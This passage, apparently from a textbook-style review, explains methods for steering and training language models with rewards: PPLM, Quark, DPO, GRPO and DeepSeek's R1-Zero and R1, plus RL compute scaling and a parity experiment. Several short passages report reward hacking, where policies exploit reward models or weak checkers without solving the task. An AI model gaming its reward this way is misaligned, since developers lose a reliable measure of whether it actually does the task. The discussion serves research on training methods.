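Branwen wanted to use the reward model's gradients to improve a text directly, but gradients can't pass through the sampling of tokens. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, December 2019) introduced a method, PPLM, that avoids this problem. PPLM changes GPT-2's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, without changing its parameters. GPT-2 stores some of these activations, called keys and values, for every token it has processed, and earlier text affects later predictions only through them.

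PPLM combines an ordinary GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and a small attribute model, which estimates how likely the text is to have a desired property. For a topic, the attribute model can be a list of words, and its score is the logarithm of their total probability of coming next. For sentiment, it is a one-layer classifier with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute. To write each token, the program makes 3 to 10 small changes to GPT-2's stored keys and values, each computed to raise the attribute score, then samples from the new probabilities. Because the classifier has to score the next token before it is chosen, the program uses an average over all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, in the classifier's calculation. This keeps the calculation differentiable but introduces some bias.

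On their own, these updates would soon produce nonsense that the attribute model scores highly. PPLM therefore includes a KL term that keeps the altered predictions close to GPT-2's. It also mixes the two sets of probabilities before sampling. Each token's altered probability is raised to a power between 0.8 and 0.95, then multiplied by its original probability raised to one minus that power.

Dathathri and colleagues tested steering, best-of-n with the attribute model as the scorer, and the two combined. Human annotators judged whether each text had the intended topic or sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

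| Method | On topic | Fluency, topic | Intended sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of several samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steering | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steering, then best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Picking the best sample worked well for sentiment, because GPT-2 often writes something cheerful or gloomy by chance. It did little for topics, since GPT-2 seldom writes about religion or outer space after an unrelated opening, so there was usually no suitable sample to pick. Steering helped with both because it changes what the model writes, but it made the sentiment samples noticeably less fluent.

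Annotators also compared PPLM side by side with the GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained with RL to write positive text. They found the intended sentiment in 84.4% of PPLM's samples and 13.3% of the RL model's. That gap probably overstates the difference, since an automatic classifier rated 77.8% of the RL model's samples as positive. The test was also small, with 45 samples per sentiment, and it used openings such as "The potato", whereas OpenAI had trained its model to continue passages from novels for 24 tokens.

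A user can adjust the strength of PPLM's steering for each text, or set it to zero to get GPT-2's ordinary output. But generating each token takes several extra forward and backward passes through the network, and the steering doesn't change the model itself. Results also varied with the attribute and the prompt. With a toxicity classifier, PPLM cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts that other researchers had optimized to provoke racist text. On ordinary prompts naming an ethnic or religious group, the rate fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

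### The reward as a label in the text

In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Branwen had guessed that prompting for "5 stars" would probably fail, even after training on many megabytes of rated text. Two years later, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, built a method on much the same idea. They added new tokens to GPT-2's vocabulary to stand for levels of reward. The method starts with a language model, a set of prompts and a scoring function, then cycles through these steps:

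1. The model writes a continuation of each prompt, and the program scores it and adds it to a pool.
2. The program sorts the whole pool by score and divides it into equal bands, usually five. Each band has its own token.
3. The model trains on samples from all the bands by next-token prediction, with the band's token in front of the prompt.
4. The program puts the top band's token in front of each prompt, and the model writes the next set of continuations.

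A KL penalty in step 3 keeps the model near the original. The program computes it exactly at each position by summing over the vocabulary, whereas PPO programs estimate it from the sampled tokens. Quark needs no value network or clipping. When the trained model is used, the program always gives it the top band's token.

In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues tried to make the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 less toxic. The reward came from Perspective, a Google service that scores how rude or disrespectful a comment is. They trained on 85,000 prompts and tested on 10,000 others and on prompts for creative writing. They ran PPO themselves and took the PPLM figures from earlier work. The table shows how often Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic. It also shows perplexity on the main test; lower perplexity means more fluent text.

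| Model | Toxic, main test | Toxic, creative writing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 59.0% | 32.6 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 |

PPLM succeeded against optimized attacks but not on these prompts. PPO and Quark both removed most of the toxicity, with Quark slightly ahead. But Perspective provided both the reward and the test scores, and each method had only one training run, so it is unclear how much of the small gap is luck. Human raters compared the two on 100 prompts from each test. On the main test, they rated each method's text less toxic than the other's in 12% of comparisons, although the paper says that Quark beat every baseline. On creative writing, Quark led by 15% to 8%. Raters found Quark's text more fluent on both tests.

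The sentiment results were similar. When the prompt was negative, GPT-2 never produced a positive continuation, while PPO did 43.1% of the time and Quark 46.6%. When the prompt was positive and the aim was negative text, 32.2% of PPO's continuations and 27.5% of Quark's were still positive.

For repetition, Lu and colleagues compared Quark with unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of tokens already in the text, and did not test PPO. On a diversity scale from 0 to 1, the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.04 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.35 with Quark, 0.61 with unlikelihood training and 0.67 with both. Raters gave the combination 3.87 out of 5 overall, compared with 2.77 for Quark and 3.00 for unlikelihood training. A purpose-built loss worked better than a reward here because repetition, unlike toxicity, is easy to express as a formula over token probabilities.

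The researchers also removed parts of Quark to see what each contributed, testing on a separate set of toxicity prompts:

| Source of samples | Training data | Toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, top band's token | All bands | 3.5% | 12.7 |
| Current model, top band's token | Top band only | 1.4% | 21.9 |
| Original GPT-2 | All bands | 18.3% | 12.5 |
| Current model, no tokens | Top band only | 14.6% | 14.2 |

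Training on the top band alone lowered toxicity further, but it nearly doubled perplexity and cut the share of distinct word pairs from 0.79 to 0.43. The labeled bad samples therefore seem to protect fluency and variety. The method in the last row is essentially filtering and retraining, and it left about four times as much toxicity as full Quark.

Branwen's question is closest to the third row, where the model learns from labeled text but never from text it wrote in response to the top label. This partly worked, since 18.3% is far below untuned GPT-2's rate of about half. Labels can therefore be used to add a reward, but they are much more effective if the model repeatedly writes for the top label and has the results scored again. Branwen was asking about good poems and good music, though, and their quality is much harder for a classifier to recognize than toxicity or sentiment, so his guess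 about quality could still be right. Other researchers have put reward labels into the pretraining text.

Lu and colleagues describe Quark as a form of reinforcement learning because it alternates between generating text and learning from the text's scores. It doesn't use the policy gradient or most of PPO's other components, but it still needs compute to sample text during training. Training took about 100 GPU-hours to reduce toxicity and about 600 to reduce repetition.

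### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the sampling and the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, needs a reference model p₀ and a fixed collection of comparisons, each with a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. It rests on reading the formula for the optimal policy backwards. With the prompt written out, the formula is

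p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[ p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

So every reward corresponds to an optimal policy, and one can recover the reward from the policy up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term contains Z(x), a sum over all possible texts that nobody can compute. But the usual model of human choices, named after Bradley and Terry, needs only a difference between two rewards:

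P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Replacing p* with the policy p that is being trained, and taking the negative logarithm, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ( β ln[ p(y_w | x) / p₀(y_w | x) ] − β ln[ p(y_l | x) / p₀(y_l | x) ] )

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with β ln(p/p₀) in place of the reward model's score. Every term is an ordinary text probability, so a program can differentiate the loss directly.

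At the start, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, so the implied chance of choosing the preferred answer is 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. Raising that chance to 73% requires a difference of 1. At β = 0.1, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's must then grow by a factor of about 22,000 from its starting value, compared with 2.7 at β = 1. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference, as it does in RL.

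The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It weights each pair by the probability the policy currently assigns to the wrong choice, so pairs the policy orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss without this weight, the model could degenerate into poor text.

"Direct Preference Optimization" tested DPO on film reviews with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on IMDb reviews, then had it complete openings of reviews. A sentiment classifier compared pairs of completions and marked the more positive one as preferred. Because the classifier was also the true reward, the researchers could measure each policy's reward exactly. They made 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, varying how far each policy could move from the reference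 model. Every 100 steps, they plotted the policy's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference. The better method on this plot is the one with the higher reward at the same KL.

DPO had the highest reward at every KL, and PPO was below it even when PPO used the classifier itself instead of a reward model fitted to the comparisons. The second result is more informative because it rules out an imperfect reward model as the reason for PPO's lower reward. PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, so PPO must have stopped short of it, as it did in OpenAI's 2019 experiments before longer training closed most of the gap. The test doesn't show that a longer or better-tuned PPO run would still get less reward than DPO. DPO's inventors also ran both methods themselves.

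On harder tasks, DPO's lead was smaller. The researchers trained GPT-J on the Reddit comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the original posters' own. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best temperature. Human judges who compared the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%. Supervised training on the preferred summaries alone barely improved the starting model, so much of what DPO learned came from the rejected summaries.

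For dialogue, the researchers tried one publicly available PPO-trained model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had started from. They therefore used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 while generating one answer per question instead of 128. The result gives little evidence of how DPO compares with well-run PPO on dialogue.

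The loss also has weaknesses that are not obvious from its derivation. It depends only on how the odds between the two answers change. If the preferred answer loses 10% of its probability and the rejected one loses half, the loss still falls, and the lost probability goes to texts that nobody has judged. The loss places no direct limit on the probability of texts outside the comparisons. In RL with a KL penalty, the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, including such texts, and the penalty applies to all of it. If people always prefer one answer to another, the DPO loss also keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever β is.

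*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement than RLHF and more stable in training. Neither advantage shows whether a policy can learn as much from a fixed set of comparisons as from new text it generates.

### Cost and fresh samples

| Method | Extra training | Cost of each output | Weights change | Learns from its own fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
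| Best-of-n | None for the language model | n outputs and n scores | No | No |
| Filter and retrain | Sampling, scoring and next-token training | One output | Yes | Yes, in each new round |
| PPLM | A tiny classifier or a word list | 3 to 10 updates per token | No | No |
| Quark | Sampling, scoring and next-token training | One output | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Training on fixed pairs | One output | Yes | No, in its basic form |

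Best-of-n or PPLM takes the fewest resources if a model will answer few questions, because nobody has to train the language model. Changing the weights once is more efficient if the model will answer millions. Of the three methods that do this, DPO needs the fewest resources for training, provided that someone has already collected the comparisons.

Quark's ablation is the clearest evidence here that training on fresh samples helps. When the samples came from the original GPT-2, 18.3% of prompts led to toxic text, compared with 3.5% when they came from the current model. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, collecting labels during training helped with summaries but not with style. In the Reddit experiment, DPO generated no new summaries during training but still did better than PPO, which generated them throughout.

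Separating new text from new judgments makes these results easier to reconcile. Quark scored every new sample with Perspective, and that score was by definition the target, so each new sample added valid information. In OpenAI's online runs, people judged the new text. In the Reddit experiment, PPO generated new text but scored it with an old reward model, which had been fitted to summaries from a different model. As the policy's output moves away from those summaries, the scores become less reliable and new samples become less useful.

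The DPO loss can be used with new comparisons as well as old ones, although Mukobi and colleagues count the lack of online exploration as a limitation of DPO. A developer can sample pairs from the current policy, have people or a program judge them, and train on them with the same formula. This brings back the work of sampling and judging but still needs no value network or policy gradient. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether the DPO policy could do without an outside judge by labeling its own answers to prompts that nobody has judged.

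## Rewards checked by a program

Some tasks need no reward model. A program can compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code on test cases. Researchers call rewards from such checks verifiable. Unlike a reward model's scores, the check stays valid as the policy changes, and it takes so little computing that the number of judgments depends mainly on how many answers the model can write. OpenAI's summarizers of 2019 learned from 60,000 human choices, while one 2025 training run at the Chinese company DeepSeek used more than 5 million automatic checks.

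BLEU and ROUGE scores also came from a program, but a correct answer is much closer to what the user wants than word overlap with a reference.

A developer can use this method only on tasks whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 models this way. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that the team excluded mathematical proofs from the training problems because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. Checking only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, as it did in STaR. DeepSeek's science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess earned the full reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. Models can also learn to get rewards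 from a weak checker without solving the task.

### GRPO step by step

DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper alternative to PPO. It does without PPO's value network, which is usually about as large as the policy, and compares several answers to the same question instead:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one question.
2. The program gives each answer a reward r, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
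3. The program computes each answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, with both statistics taken over the group.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

Suppose the policy writes 8 answers and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success has a large effect. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a mistake that the answer later corrects.

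If all 8 answers fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. When the policy solves a question 1% of the time, 92% of groups of 8 contain no correct answer, and so do 85% of groups of 16. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because GRPO computes an answer's advantage only by comparing it with the others in its group. DAPO, a later variant, filters out questions with no correct answers, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't help the policy solve those questions.

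Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. The absolute values of the advantages add up to 8 in a group with 4 correct answers out of 8, and to 5.3 in a group with 1 correct. Without the division, the sums are 4 and 1.75. The division gives relatively more weight to questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division for this reason. The choice seems to matter little in practice. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with no division, division within each group and division across the whole batch.

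A value network is hard to train on long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote, so a partial answer gives little indication of the final reward. DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting of λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the value network's estimates instead of the final reward. When λ was set to minimize this reliance, PPO nearly matched GRPO. GRPO's main advantage in this test was therefore that it needed less tuning and memory.

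### Clipping and the KL term

In full, GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

min( u × A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × D

Here u is the same probability ratio as in PPO. On the first update after sampling, u is 1 and nothing is clipped, so GRPO amounts to REINFORCE with the group's mean as the baseline. Clipping matters when training makes several updates from the same set of samples. DeepSeek drew 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy had been updated 15 times since it produced the answers.

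At OpenAI's 2019 setting of ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises to 0.012. DAPO raises the upper limit so that the probabilities of such rare tokens can rise further, which helps preserve variety. In the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which let a token in a correct answer keep contributing until its probability reached eleven times its starting value. Wrong answers had no limit, because 1 − ε is negative and a ratio of probabilities cannot be. Guo and colleagues report that a lower ε can cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one can make training unstable.

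The last term estimates the KL divergence from a reference model:

D = p_ref/p − ln(p_ref/p) − 1

D is zero if the policy and the reference give a token the same probability, 0.19 if the policy gives it twice the reference's probability, and 0.31 if the policy gives it half. PPO's per-token penalty can add up to a large total over a long answer, so DeepSeek's researchers put D in the loss partly to avoid discouraging length. D is the estimate whose gradient Shah and colleagues found to be biased.

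For R1-Zero, the first of the R1 models, DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's movement without keeping it close to the base model. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, the formula for the optimal policy implies that ten periods would have the same effect as one period with a tenth of the β.

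Many later recipes drop the KL term. The starting algorithm of Khatri and colleagues omits it, in line with several large-scale training reports, and so does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. The policy has to stay near familiar text when a reward model scores it, but not when a program checks its answers. A policy that trains for thousands of steps on hard problems may also need to move far from its starting point. Dropping the term also saves memory, because GRPO with a program as the checker keeps two of PPO's four networks, and without the KL term it keeps only the policy.

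But the KL penalty also kept text fluent, which a check on the final answer doesn't do. Some developers have kept the penalty for stability. ProRL, a long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, used it along with other measures to prevent training from failing.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the cleanest large test of adding a reward to a pretrained predictor. InstructGPT had learned from written demonstrations before its RL began, but Guo and colleagues applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples would restrict the ways of reasoning the model could discover.

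The researchers used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference or the code passed its tests, and the format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside the tags. Neither depended on the content of the reasoning. The researchers avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale RL.

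Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Each accuracy check gave a yes or a no, so the checks together supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. By comparison, the base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens.

Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose from about 55% to 90%.

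The table compares R1-Zero with three other models. DeepSeek-V3 is R1-Zero's base model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and RL, R1 is DeepSeek's final reasoning model, and o1 is the OpenAI model that DeepSeek wanted R1 to match. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA tests graduate-level science, Codeforces ranks competitive programmers, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval compares answers to everyday requests.

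| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| CNMO 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| IF-Eval | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% | – |

Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the mathematics scores. DeepSeek removed pretraining texts that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question, including about six million mathematics texts. This filter misses paraphrases, so the data may still contain reworded questions from older tests. But R1-Zero also scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek-V3 on CNMO 2024, which took place after the base model's data ended in July 2024.

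R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, with hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning, although the reward had no term for length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The longer answers were also partly due to the length limit, which the team doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

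The algorithm itself can also lengthen answers. Many versions of GRPO average the objective over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as each token in one of 1,000. This favors long wrong answers over short ones. Guo and colleagues' published formula has no such average, so it is unclear whether this affected R1-Zero.

Before any reward was added, the base model had also been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning, more than GPT-2 had. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining data included a large amount of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't add these answers deliberately. It is therefore unclear how far the reward created new abilities and how far it brought out existing ones.

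Other teams have used the same approach on a much smaller scale. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the results, lists a 7-billion-parameter model that Xiaomi trained with GRPO directly after pretraining, with accuracy as the only reward.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. Its base model had read mostly those two languages, and neither reward rule favoured keeping to one. It was also poor at following instructions and at ordinary requests, as its IF-Eval and AlpacaEval scores show. DeepSeek repaired these faults in four stages to produce R1:

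1. The team collected thousands of correct answers from R1-Zero, had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more readable style, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
2. It trained the result with GRPO and added a language reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.
3. It sampled new answers from this model, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again.
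4. In a second RL stage of 1,700 steps, it combined the rule-based rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

The first stage lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and RL then raised it to 74.0%. The final R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME and lower on CNMO and GPQA, but it was much better at programming, following instructions and everyday requests. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the language reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores.

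R1 matched o1 on most of these tests in January 2025, but newer models have since done much better. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, R1 solved 49.2% of the problems. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing company's blog post, reports 87.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison is rough, and R1 was weak at software because DeepSeek had used little RL there, as the tests were slow to run.

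### How results grow with RL compute

Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger pretraining run will lower the prediction loss. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, looked for a similar rule for RL and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. Their main experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. They fitted the share of correct answers R to the amount of RL compute C with an S-shaped curve:

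R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the paper's recommended recipe, B was about 2. At that value, the model has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times.

They tested the formula on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

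Different recipes had different ceilings, and some that did well early fell behind later. Numerical precision was surprisingly important. The program that writes answers and the program that updates the network compute slightly different token probabilities, which distorts the ratio u. In the early experiments, computing the final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while ceilings varied by only about 0.02 between repeated runs. Dropping questions on which every answer got the same reward also raised the ceiling, as did retiring questions the model already solved at least 90% of the time. With all the improvements combined, however, undoing any single one had little effect on the ceiling.

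Llama-4 Scout, a much larger pretrained model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the RL compute. Allowing up to 32,000 tokens of output instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the performance ceiling.

These curves describe scores on new problems of the kind the model trained on, and give much weaker evidence about other tasks. More compute meant more passes over the same questions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the paper's training data almost perfectly. In mathematics, both made reliable predictions up to twice the compute used for the fit, but predictions for coding and planning varied more. The simpler rule has no ceiling, so it must fail before the score passes 100%. But the plateau usually appears only late in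 training, beyond what most developers can afford, so a ceiling estimated from an early part of a run is uncertain.

### RL's share of training compute

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The essay describes a shift since then towards using more compute for RL. The extent of this shift is mostly secret.

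DeepSeek provides the clearest compute figures. R1-Zero's RL took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Khatri and colleagues put this training at 3.75% of pretraining compute, compared with under 2% for InstructGPT. Producing R1 from R1-Zero took another 46,000 GPU-hours.

RL's share of GPU-hours overstates its share of calculations, because RL spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than training does. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining uses 15% to 35%. At the middle of both ranges, an hour of RL performs half as many calculations as an hour of pretraining, and R1-Zero's share falls to about 1.9%.

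RL compute has since risen more than tenfold from o1 to OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. These ratios don't show RL's share of total compute. In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm, reported that the leading companies were concentrating on raising RL spending.

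At least one model may have used more compute for RL than went into pretraining its base model. Digital Applied reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed this about its Composer 1.5 model. The post also claims that the same is true at frontier laboratories generally, but it supports this by citing R1, whose RL took only a few percent of its pretraining compute. In an essay on the cost of running reasoning models, Epoch AI calls the public data on RL scaling thin and adds that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, even accurate figures for older models would be a poor guide to how much compute laboratories use for RL today.

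## What reward needs from the pretrained model and whether it adds to it

It is hard to tell how much of R1-Zero's ability was new, because its base model had already been trained on so much worked mathematics. Other researchers have run smaller experiments in which they control the pretraining data. Their results show fairly clearly that reward needs a pretrained model that already produces good answers some of the time. Researchers still disagree about whether reward also leads a model to solutions it could not have produced before, partly because they measure this in different ways.

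### The parity of 50 bits

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained a network to output the product of a row of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1. The product is −1 if the row has an odd number of −1s and 1 otherwise, so the task is to find the parity of 50 bits. The network had GPT-2's architecture but started from random parameters, so it had not been trained on any other text.

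Each training answer was either short, giving only the product, or long, showing the working as the running product after each number. For the row 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, the short answer is −1 and the long answer is 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. In the main experiment, a quarter of the answers were long.

Long answers are easy to learn, because each token depends only on the previous running product and one new number. For a short answer, the network has to combine all 50 numbers in a single step. Changing any one of them flips the answer, so a network that has worked out 49 of the 50 still does no better than chance. Theorists believe a network needs exponentially many examples to learn the function from short answers. Even a transformer (GPT-2's type of network) with few layers can represent the function, so size isn't the obstacle.

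Tsilivis and colleagues trained such networks by next-token prediction on up to 12.8 million sequences. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, accuracy stayed at about 50%. When they switched to RL, accuracy rose to 100% almost immediately, after far fewer sequences than pretraining had used, and the answers grew from 1 token to 50. GRPO, REINFORCE and STaR all produced this jump, except that STaR was unstable when it combined a high sampling temperature with a reward for the final answer alone.

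### Why correct answers became longer

Greedy decoding did not show most of what the network had learned in pretraining. When the researchers sampled from its probabilities instead, about 25% of its answers were long, the same share as in its training data, and almost all of the long answers were correct. The other 75% were short guesses, half of them correct, so its accuracy under sampling was about 62.5%.

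STaR keeps the correct samples and trains on them. Suppose 250 of 1,000 samples are long and all of these are correct, while 375 of the 750 short ones are correct. Long answers then make up 250 of the 625 samples kept, or 0.40. If the network learns this new mixture, the next 1,000 samples contain 400 long answers, all correct, and 300 correct short ones, so the share of long answers among the samples kept rises to 0.57. At these pass rates, each round turns a share p into 2p/(1 + p), which doubles the odds of a long answer.

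| Rounds of STaR | Share of long answers | Sampled accuracy | Chance of continuing after the first number | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.40 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 70.0% | 0.57 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 78.6% | 0.73 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 86.4% | 0.84 | 100% |

The table shows the results of this calculation, not of a particular run. Greedy accuracy jumps because it depends on whether stopping or continuing is more probable after the first token. Every long answer starts by repeating the first number of the row, and a short answer, which the network can only guess, matches that number half the time. The first number is therefore always the most probable first token. Before any reward, 250 long answers and 375 short ones out of 1,000 start with it, so stopping is more probable. Greedy decoding then outputs the first number alone, which equals the product half the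 time. After one round, the counts are 400 long and 300 short, so greedy decoding continues to the end and gets the answer right.

The decision changes when p exceeds (1 − p)/2, which happens when p is greater than one third. Tsilivis and colleagues found about the same threshold in pretraining without any reward. Networks learned to solve the puzzle when more than a third of the answers in their training data were long.

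In this experiment, as in R1-Zero's training, the reward has no term for length. Answers become longer only because long ones are more often correct. The same effect may partly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer, although a large model's answers do not fall neatly into two types.

### How rare the worked examples can be

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this process works for a simpler model built from linear predictors, when the reward checks every step. After pretraining, the model writes long answers in proportion to their share of the data, p, and greedy decoding fails if p is below one third. STaR then makes greedy decoding perfect after a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. By the doubling rule, a share of 1 in 1,000 takes 9 rounds and a share of 1 in a million takes 19.

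Pretraining is the more demanding stage, because the model has to see enough long worked examples to learn from them. The theorem covers the whole process only if the share of these examples does not shrink exponentially with the number of bits, d. A share of 1/d² meets this condition, and is 1 in 2,500 at 50 bits. The theorem does not cover a share of 1/2^d, which is about 1 in 10¹⁵ at 50 bits, so small that the network would almost certainly never see a worked example.

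The experiments also show that RL could fail when the network had learned too little in pretraining. When the researchers started RL too early, the network's answers sometimes grew longer without becoming correct. They also trained networks to multiply two 7-digit numbers, with working shown in 10% of the examples. None of the three runs learned from the worked examples during pretraining, and RL then failed. With 5-digit numbers and working in a quarter of the examples, pretraining succeeded, and RL raised greedy accuracy from about 0 to 100%. For rows of only 11 or 12 bits, networks eventually learned to solve the parity puzzle from prediction alone, so RL only saved time.

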